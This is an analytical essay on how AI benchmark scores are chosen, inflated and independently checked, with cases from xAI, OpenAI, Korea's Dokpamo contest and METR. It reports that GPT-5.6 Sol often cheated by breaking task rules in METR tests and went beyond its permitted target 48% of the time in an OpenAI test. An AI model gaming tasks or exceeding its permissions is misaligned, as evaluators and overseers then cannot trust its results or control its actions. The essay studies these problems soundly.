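A vendor doesn't need a second run to change the ranking if it can choose how to count the results. Many benchmarks give a model several attempts at each task, and testers can combine these in at least three ways. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@4 is the share it solves at least once in four attempts, and pass^4 (read "pass hat four") is the share it solves in all four. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, then for that task

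pass@1 = p, pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and pass^4 = p⁴.

Suppose model A has a 60% chance of solving every task. Model B always solves 55% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 55% | A, by 5 points |
| pass@4 | 97% | 55% | A, by 42 points |
| pass^4 | 13% | 55% | B, by 42 points |

All six scores are accurate. Pass@4 is a sensible metric for someone who can check answers easily, such as a programmer with good automatic tests, because one success in four attempts is enough. Pass^4 suits a company that wants an agent to handle refunds unsupervised, where one failure in four would be a serious problem. The comparison becomes misleading when a vendor looks at all three results and then presents the most flattering one as the natural measure of ability. It is even more misleading if the vendor uses one metric for its own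 model and another for its rival's.

In February 2025, OpenAI employees accused xAI of doing this with Grok 3. xAI had published a chart in which two Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Grok's top scores used cons@64, in which a model answers each question 64 times and the tester marks only its most common answer. The chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score, and o3-mini-high beat both Grok models on first attempts. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

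Models A and B show why voting can matter so much. If model A's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the correct answer would nearly always be the most common of its 64 answers. Its score would then rise from 60% to almost 100%, while model B's would stay at 55%.

OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same chance of success on every task, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%, so there must be many tasks that it almost never solves.

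Astra leads Sol by a similar margin on both metrics, 32 points with one attempt and 31 with four. But a vendor comparing failure rates instead could say that Sol fails nearly four times as often as Astra with one attempt, or 39 times as often with four. OpenAI put the single-attempt scores in its table and the four-attempt scores in the text, so readers can make either comparison.

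## Why do benchmarks measure less well once vendors compete on them?

Choosing a flattering metric changes only the number a vendor publishes, but competition over benchmarks can also change the models, because vendors may train them for the tests that customers read about. Social scientists described a similar problem in central banking and schools in the 1970s.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply and prices rise together. If it then restricts the money supply to control prices, banks and borrowers change their behaviour, and the two may stop moving together.

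According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart and independently of him. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In 1976 Campbell applied this to schools, arguing that achievement tests can be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence but lose their value when the scores become the goal of teaching.

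The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's but probably too strong, since a measure can get worse and still be useful.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each involves a goal, such as general coding ability, and a measurable stand-in for it, such as a benchmark score.

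"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls the simplest mechanism regressional: anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. A vendor that publishes the best of several runs makes the problem worse, but the problem would exist even if every vendor ran each test once, because the model at the top of a table has usually been lucky as well as good.

In the extremal case, the score tracks ability over the usual range but not at the extremes. For example, OpenAI found faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified that suggest the highest fair score is about 84%. Below that level, a higher score probably meant a better model. If a vendor reported 90%, the last six points would come from something other than skill, such as the model's memory of the published fixes.

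In the causal mechanism, somebody raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but selecting for length alone does not improve them. A vendor that trains its model to write at length may therefore please human voters or AI graders without making the model more useful. Meta's long-winded Arena version of Llama 4 may be an example, and Anthropic's adjustment of its HealthBench score for answer length is a sensible precaution.

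Adversarial failures arise because people with different aims respond to the measure. Buyers use a benchmark to find a capable model, while the vendor wants to make a sale. Once the vendor knows which benchmark buyers consult, it can pay for training data that imitates that benchmark's tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which officials offered a reward for dead cobras and some people started breeding cobras to collect it.

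### How far to discount a high score

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as ability plus random error, which makes it possible to calculate how much of a high score is likely to be luck. Suppose the abilities of the models taking a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 4. Each score also contains an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The expected ability of a model that scores 70 is then

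expected ability = mean + [ability variance / (ability variance + error variance)] × (score − mean)

= 60 + [4² / (4² + 3²)] × (70 − 60) = 66.4.

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models, here 16/25 or 64%. On average, 6.4 of the model's 10 points above the mean come from ability and 3.6 from luck, so its expected ability is 66.4. A model can score 70 with an ability of 70 and no luck, or with an ability of 66 and four points of luck. The second is more likely because models with an ability of 70 are much rarer than models with an ability of 66. The true ability has a standard deviation of 2.4 around 66.4, which gives a 93% chance that it is below 70.

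Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional error as the easiest of the four kinds to correct, because Bayes' theorem, which gives the formula, is enough. But a reader needs to know both spreads to use the formula, and most launch tables omit even the spread of the error.

Shrinkage does not change the order of two models whose scores are equally noisy. Scores of 70 and 65 shrink to 66.4 and 63.2, so the model with the higher score is still more likely to be better, but its expected lead is smaller. The order can change if one score is more reliable. A model that scores 69 with an error of 1 point has an expected ability of 68.5, higher than the 66.4 of the model that scored 70 with an error of 3 points.

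Competition can narrow the spread of ability and widen the spread of errors. As vendors catch up with one another, their models' abilities become more similar. If the spread of ability falls from 4 to 2, a model that scores 70 has an expected ability of only 63.1. The expected ability is also 63.1 if the spread of ability stays at 4 but the spread of errors doubles to 6, perhaps because some vendors train hard for the test and others don't.

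### Picking a number or shaping the model

People often use "benchmaxxing" for two practices that take different evidence to detect. A vendor can publish its luckiest run, which inflates the score without changing the model. It can also train the model for the test, which does change the model and may raise the score repeatably.

| Check | Vendor published a lucky run | Vendor shaped the model to the test | Model improved generally |
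|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same questions again | Score tends to fall | Score holds | Score holds |
| Write new questions of the same kind | Score tends to fall | Falls if the model memorised answers, may hold if it practised similar tasks | Score holds |
| Use a different test of the same skill | No matching gain | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Inspect the vendor's test records | Better runs chosen from several | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
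| Inspect the training data | Nothing unusual | Test questions or close imitations | Broad practice material |

These processes can overlap. A vendor that tests five checkpoints and releases the one with the best score has selected both the model and the score it reports.

Shaping is also a matter of degree. In the most extreme case, a vendor trains its model on the test's own questions. Branford and Kraft describe a milder form on SWE-bench, where developers are thought to choose training examples that closely resemble the test's tasks, with effects similar to memorisation. In a still milder case, a vendor may notice that its model is bad at using a command line and train it on thousands of varied command-line tasks. This is ordinary development, and it should raise scores on tests the vendor never looked at.

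Outsiders can carry out the first three checks but rarely see a vendor's test records or training data. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath, had agreed only verbally not to train its o3 model on the benchmark. OpenAI may well have kept the agreement, but nobody outside the company could check.

### What vendors stand to gain

Customers can rarely test several models on their own work before choosing one, so many rely on published rankings, as do journalists. Branford and Kraft list recognition, downloads, citations and public trust among the rewards for coming first. A high rank also helps a company hire and probably helps it attract investors, who find the models as hard to compare as customers do. Branford and Kraft also point out that the EU's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, so the results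 can affect whether a company may sell a product.

With these rewards, a vendor loses customers if it is the only one that doesn't report selectively. Suppose two vendors have equally good models that would each score 80 in a typical run, and selective reporting adds three points. If the reported scores tie, 100 customers split evenly. Otherwise, 60 of them choose the model with the higher score. The table shows how many customers the first vendor gets.

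| | Rival reports modestly | Rival inflates |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor reports modestly | 50 | 40 |
| First vendor inflates | 60 | 50 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each wins ten more customers by inflating its score, whatever the other does. But if both inflate, each ends up with 50 customers, the same as if neither had, and readers see two scores of 83 that should be 80. Experienced readers may make this worse. If they assume that everyone inflates and subtract three points from every score, they will treat an honest 80 as a 77.

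Vendors have less reason to inflate scores if they are likely to be caught and buyers punish them for it, as some did with Meta after Llama 4. Score inflation also doesn't require bad faith. Branford and Kraft argue that much of the harm from benchmarking comes from normal practices that each company can defend individually.

### South Korea's national model contest

In August 2026 the South Korean science ministry eliminated one of the four teams in the second round of Dokpamo, a contest to develop national AI models. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that each remaining team would get about 1,000 B200 chips, which cost about 40 billion won to lease.

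Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index counted for 25 of the 100 points. Other benchmarks, run by a government agency, counted for 15, expert ratings for 35 and user ratings for 25. *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry used some benchmarks proposed by the teams in the first round. After the switch to the index, teams could no longer propose tests that favored their own models, but they all had the same published benchmark to aim for.

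The benchmark ranking changed sharply between rounds. LG AI Research had the best benchmark result in the first round and the lowest index score in the second, according to 서 (2026), *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*. Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 employees, came first on the index but last overall, according to the final totals in a column, 이 (2026), *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*.

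| Team | Index score | Contest points from the index (out of 25) | Final total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 11.75 | 65.8 |

Each index point was worth a quarter of a contest point, so Motif would have needed about 13 more index points to catch LG. Teams therefore had less incentive to train for the index than one might infer from the dispute about it, though none could have known the margins in advance.

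The dispute concerned AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas on benchmarks and sells data and training methods to improve them. AfterQuery approached the contestants around July and offered to raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. It later said on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model and advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. Two of the four were among the nine tests in the index at the time, and a third had been in an earlier version.

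Motif's chief executive denied training for the score in an interview with 서 (2026), *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*. The executive said that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent tasks, that a generally useful model needs such data, and that the scores rose because the model became a better agent.

The public evidence can't settle this. The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had reviewed the matter and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"* (김, 2026) reported that the firm looks for such problems by examining models' answers, reasoning, logs and score distributions. But the firm would not say whether it had ever found a case or what it would do about one. Critics objected that outputs can't reveal how a company trained its model. The review is therefore reasonable evidence against crude memorisation,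 but much weaker evidence about purchased practice tasks.

Training for AfterQuery's listed benchmarks probably doesn't explain all of Motif's lead. If the nine tests counted equally, a gain of 20 points on each of two tests would raise the index by 4.4 points, less than half of Motif's 10-point lead over Upstage. Motif's low user ratings, 14.1 points out of 25, also don't prove that its benchmark scores overstated its model's ability, because a small company may have had a less polished product. One industry critic asked Motif to publish its performance before and after it used AfterQuery's data. Those results would help most if they included tests that the data did not target.

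The ministry said the benchmaxxing allegations played no part in its decision, but it is reconsidering the rules. For the third round, it plans to use a "moving target", a standard agreed with the contestants and adjusted as the technology changes (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). This would make it harder to train for a fixed test, but the contestants would again help choose how the ministry judges them.

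In a post quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested using outside indexes only as a pass mark or with a weight of 20–30%. Lee argued that any higher weight would mean optimising the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. The second round's 25% weight was already within that range, but it did not prevent the dispute.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

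Pressure to do well on a measure can also leave testers unsure how to score the results, as happened to METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human, not how long the model runs. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, breaking a task's rules instead of solving it as intended, more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

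| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured performance. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%, so the same ten runs could put the model's time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks.

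Each rule also has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

The ranking also depends on how cheating is counted. Under METR's standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far above METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, although a fair comparison would apply the new rule to Mythos as well. Estimates that high are unreliable anyway, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

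METR had a scoring rule before it saw the results, but it had to decide afterwards whether the rule still gave a meaningful answer, because so many important runs now depended on it. Publishing 11.3 hours without comment would also have been a choice. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement, which was probably the best solution. A vendor in the same position could have advertised whichever figure it liked.

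Without a reliable estimate of its own, METR depended more on OpenAI's numbers. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### When a targeted measure still works

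A benchmark can remain useful despite Goodhart's law, even when vendors compete on it. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes efforts to separate cases where optimising a stand-in helps the real goal from cases where it does harm. The difference depends partly on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the score is modelled as the goal plus an error, normally distributed errors cause only a very weak form of the law. In that case, as in the shrinkage example, a higher score is less impressive than it looks but still a good sign.

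If extreme errors are more common than extreme ability, the highest scores can instead go with lower ability. Take the earlier models, with a mean ability of 60 and a standard deviation of 4, and suppose that 49 in 50 have accurate scores while one in 50 has memorised enough answers to gain 25 points. A model that scores 70 almost certainly has an ability of 70. But an ability of 85 would be more than six standard deviations above the mean, so a buyer who picked a model for its top score of 85 would almost certainly get one with an average ability of about 60.

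A benchmark can therefore stay informative if no vendor can gain much by gaming it. Combining many different tests helps, because a vendor then has to game several of them to raise the total. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University made a related point about the Korean contest, saying that a good model scores well on any evaluation. Equal inflation also does little harm to rankings. If every vendor gains three points, all the scores are too high but the order stays right.

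Competition also does less damage to a benchmark when the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the model. Training for a test does little harm if its tasks are varied and close to the work customers want done, because the training also makes the model better at that work. Motif's defence would be good if its gains carried over to other agent tasks. When a test is narrow and its answers are public, memorising them is easier than learning the skill.

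Testers can also replace questions before vendors adapt to them. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 40%. Its co-founder George Cameron denied in an interview that this was a response to the Motif dispute (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). On the old version, GPT-6 Astra had tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for fifth place with a score of 61 (서, 2026, *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*). A day later, it ranked second on the new version.

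That jump may mean that the old tests no longer captured the improvement from Sol to Astra, or that the new tests happen to suit Astra. Separating these explanations would require results from tests that neither OpenAI nor Artificial Analysis chose.

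## Do independent tests bear out vendors' scores?

When outsiders run the same benchmark on the same model, they usually get a score within a few points of the vendor's. Larger gaps tend to arise because the vendor tested a different version of the model or used more generous settings. Accurate scores can also give a misleading overall picture, because the vendor chose which benchmarks to show. Independent tests can expose these problems, but testers' own choices also affect which model ranks first.

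### Evidence that most scores hold up

Epoch AI compared vendors' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions. For each of eight companies, it took the best-performing model that it had tested itself, from releases between 2023 and 2025. It then calculated

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error.

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would be statistically significant at the 95% level.

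| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
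| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the differences is close to statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test would usually miss small ones. The standard error is 2.7 points, so a published score has to exceed the independent one by about 5.3 points for the difference to be significant. If a vendor added three points to its score, the test would detect this only about one time in five.

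The test is also more lenient than it needs to be, because Epoch AI's standard error seems to include chance variation from the choice of benchmark questions. The vendors used the same questions, so that variation cancels out when their scores are compared with Epoch AI's.

Mistral did not publish a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Vendors reported seven scores themselves. Six of these are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the vendors' scores are an average of 1.1 points higher. Epoch AI's standard errors give that average a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to 3.1 points. The vendors may therefore not have inflated their scores at all, or they may have inflated them by more than Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench.

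GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce, since the model only has to pick an answer. Vendors' scores can differ more from outside testers' scores on agent benchmarks, where the harness strongly affects the result.

A broader comparison found a larger gap. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project for the AI safety fellowship programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores, each pair from a vendor and an outside tester running the same model on the same benchmark. The vendors' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

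The average probably overstates how much a typical vendor exaggerates. The interval's width implies that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The distribution also has a long tail of large positive gaps, so a minority of pairs could account for much of the average. SPAR's *How We Built This* illustrates the method with a model whose two GPQA scores differ by only 0.2 points.

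Some of the gaps may also come from mismatched tests. An AI model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases and judged whether test conditions were comparable when the sources did not describe them. SPAR's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards choosing reasoning versions of models for comparison. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data from both vendors and independent testers, so nobody has checked most published scores this way.

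For coding, LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* reports a correlation of 0.79 across 49 models between vendors' claims and other evidence, including verified benchmarks, community results and votes on the site. This suggests that the claims help tell strong coding models from weak ones. It doesn't show that they are accurate, because the correlation would be the same if every vendor added five points to its scores.

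Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives a rule of thumb that these results support. A large gap between two models' scores is good evidence that the higher-scoring model is better, but selective reporting and differences in method often outweigh a small gap.

### Comparing a score with the model's other scores

Outsiders can look for suspicious scores without running any tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a single capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, then chose the values that best fitted the formula

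expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. GPT-5's estimated capability is 2.65, so it should score about 80% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4. If OpenAI published a score of 95%, that would be 15 points higher than GPT-5's other results suggest, and outsiders would have a reason to investigate.

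The formula predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That would be surprising if vendors had wildly inflated their scores on a few favourite benchmarks, but the remaining 19% could easily include inflation of a few points.

Ho and colleagues found some consistent exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues interpret this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks with images.

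That interpretation is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had trained narrowly for SWE-bench. The method also can't detect when a vendor inflates all its scores equally, because the formula would assign its model a higher capability. Google DeepMind funded the research and employs two of the authors, which matters when the paper compares DeepMind's models with a rival's, though the code is public.

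### Where outside tests have disagreed

The best-known disagreement is over o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. OpenAI said that o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports several possible reasons for the lower score. Epoch AI noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI's and 290 for its own. ARC Prize, which had tested an earlier version, said OpenAI had since tuned the model for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computation than the one it tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, so its benchmark results might differ.

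The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if the larger set included all 180 original problems and all 29 correct answers were to those, o3 would have scored only 16% on the original set. OpenAI's first figure may well have been accurate for a more expensive model than the one it later sold. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, obtained with less computation, that was close to Epoch AI's result.

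The dispute was also awkward for Epoch AI because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI did not disclose this until OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch AI still published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's headline claim, which suggests that OpenAI did not control Epoch AI's results. OpenAI's exclusive access to many of the problems remained a separate concern.

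An older disagreement is harder to explain by a change of model. Google's 2023 paper on Gemini reported 71.8% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, but outside researchers got 65.2%, according to *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026). Both tests gave the model five worked examples before each question. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a gap of 6.6 points is far too large to be luck. Differences in how the testers worded the prompt or extracted answers are more likely causes.

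Independent testers can also confirm a vendor's scores and still reach a different conclusion about the model. The website Live in the Future describes tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 by CAISI, a US government body. The model looked competitive on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, but not on CAISI's full set. It scored within 10 points of a stronger rival in mathematics, but trailed by 25 points on cyber operations and by 33 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 46% against the rival's 79%. The gap was 18 points on PortBench, which CAISI built so that developers could not train for it.

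DeepSeek may simply have concentrated on mathematics and reported what its model did best. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it isn't neutral, because it is part of the US government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

### Independent results for GPT-6 Astra

The first outside results for Astra were less impressive than OpenAI's description of it as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model". On launch day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The French technology site LeMagIT reported the next day that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI, another testing company, had found a major advance.

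Astra tied with Sol overall because its gains and losses largely cancelled out. It scored six points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, its hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate only from the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so when Astra didn't know an answer, it avoided giving a wrong one about half the time, compared with 8% of the time for Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra hallucinates less, although the rate measures something different from OpenAI's internal test.

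Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than Sol on four tests. Astra scored two or three points lower on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The largest drop was about 80 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's own set of professional tasks across 44 occupations. On the usual Elo scale, that means Sol's work would beat Astra's in about 61% of comparisons.

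EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI created. OpenAI may have had a good reason, and its own version of the test might have given a better result. But a reader of the launch post could not have known that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on an outside version of the test.

Astra's supporters blamed the tests. As 서 reported, The Decoder argued that existing benchmarks had failed to capture the model's real progress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a generational leap, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Both men benefit commercially from that view, but later results give some support to the argument about the benchmarks.

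| Measure | Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| Artificial Analysis, Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 | 65 |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| Epoch AI, software engineering | 164 | 167 | – |

Astra went from a tie with Sol to a six-point lead between those two versions of the Intelligence Index. The change began the day after launch, when Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests of office work on which Astra had beaten Sol. Astra gained about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which involves projects that take people several weeks. It scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over professional documents, compared with 28.2% for Sol and 26.2% for Fable 5.1.

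Artificial Analysis removed the customer support test when it introduced version 4.3. By the time it introduced version 5 on 27 October, it had also dropped the other three tests on which it had reported a decline for Astra.

These changes don't show that Artificial Analysis favoured OpenAI. It had been planning version 5 for months, and Anthropic's models led AA-Briefcase. More likely, the newer tests resemble the long, multi-step work that vendors now train their models to do. But Artificial Analysis had published Astra's AA-Briefcase result before it added that test to the index. Even an independent tester can choose its benchmarks after seeing the results, and readers then have to trust its reasons.

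*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra ranks first overall on Epoch AI's index and sets a record of 170 in mathematics, but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Artificial Analysis also put Fable 5.1 ahead on coding agents. Both results count against OpenAI's statement that Astra is state of the art in software engineering, even if every coding score in OpenAI's table is accurate. However, Epoch AI's index may not be fully independent, because it uses the Rosetta Stone method and Epoch AI's database includes scores that vendors reported themselves.

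Independent testers also disagree with one another. As of 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gave Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon 68.9% and Astra 63.1%. Three weeks later, on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, Astra scored 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. Both firms run their own tests, so neither ranking depends on a vendor's figures. They use different tasks and settings, and a customer choosing between these two models would pick a different one depending on which ranking they followed.

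### What an outside tester can and can't fix

An outside tester has little reason to rerun a test after a disappointing score or publish only the luckiest run. It can also test every model on the same version of a benchmark with the same harness, which removes many of the mismatches in launch tables. The tester still has to choose the harness, though. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that isn't designed for any particular vendor's model. It used Terminus 2 for the previous version, according to a copy of its announcement archived by the newsletter The Code.

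The choice of questions can also favour some models. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticise Humanity's Last Exam because its makers selected questions that five particular models had all failed. Those models start at a disadvantage, and a new model may look better only because it makes different mistakes. If models A and B can each solve half of all tasks, a test made up only of tasks that A solves and B fails would still give A 100% and B 0%.

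Testers also depend on vendors for early access. Artificial Analysis published its Astra results on launch day, when OpenAI was releasing the model only to a limited set of organisations, so OpenAI presumably gave Artificial Analysis early access. A vendor could refuse early access to a tester whose last report it disliked. Launch coverage would then rely on the vendor's figures until the tester could buy access.

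Even paying customers cannot check some results. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it ran the model without the safeguards that apply to the public product. An outsider using an ordinary account might get a much lower score because the model refuses to write the attacks. Outsiders could check the claim only if OpenAI gave them a less restricted version.

Cost also limits independent testing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the cost of running its index on the model at $3,013. A firm can afford that for an important release, but the bill grows quickly if it tests several effort levels, repeats runs and includes rival models. GardenBench cites an academic project that spent $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, and an estimate that the cost of testing leading models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Testers can accept money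 from vendors to cover these costs, as Epoch AI has from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but readers may then doubt their independence.

Because testing is expensive, most testers also evaluate a model once, around its launch, and the vendor may change it later. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues address this with a set of about 100 simple tasks that costs less than $50 to run on all their models. They ran it daily in the second half of August 2026 and found that the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. A trial in July suggested that Sol had got worse within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model.

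Daily testing helps to spot such changes, but on a test this short, models with similar scores would sometimes swap ranks by chance.

Outsiders are least able to check a vendor's internal benchmarks, which include many measures of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend). OpenAI based part of its claim about Astra's alignment on a new in-house test. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks, and OpenAI counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

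That zero is more reassuring the more attempts it is based on. If a model never misbehaves in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n. Zero in 50 attempts is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 1,000 with up to 0.3%. Outsiders would also need to see the tasks to judge whether they were realistic and whether Astra might have recognised that it was being tested.

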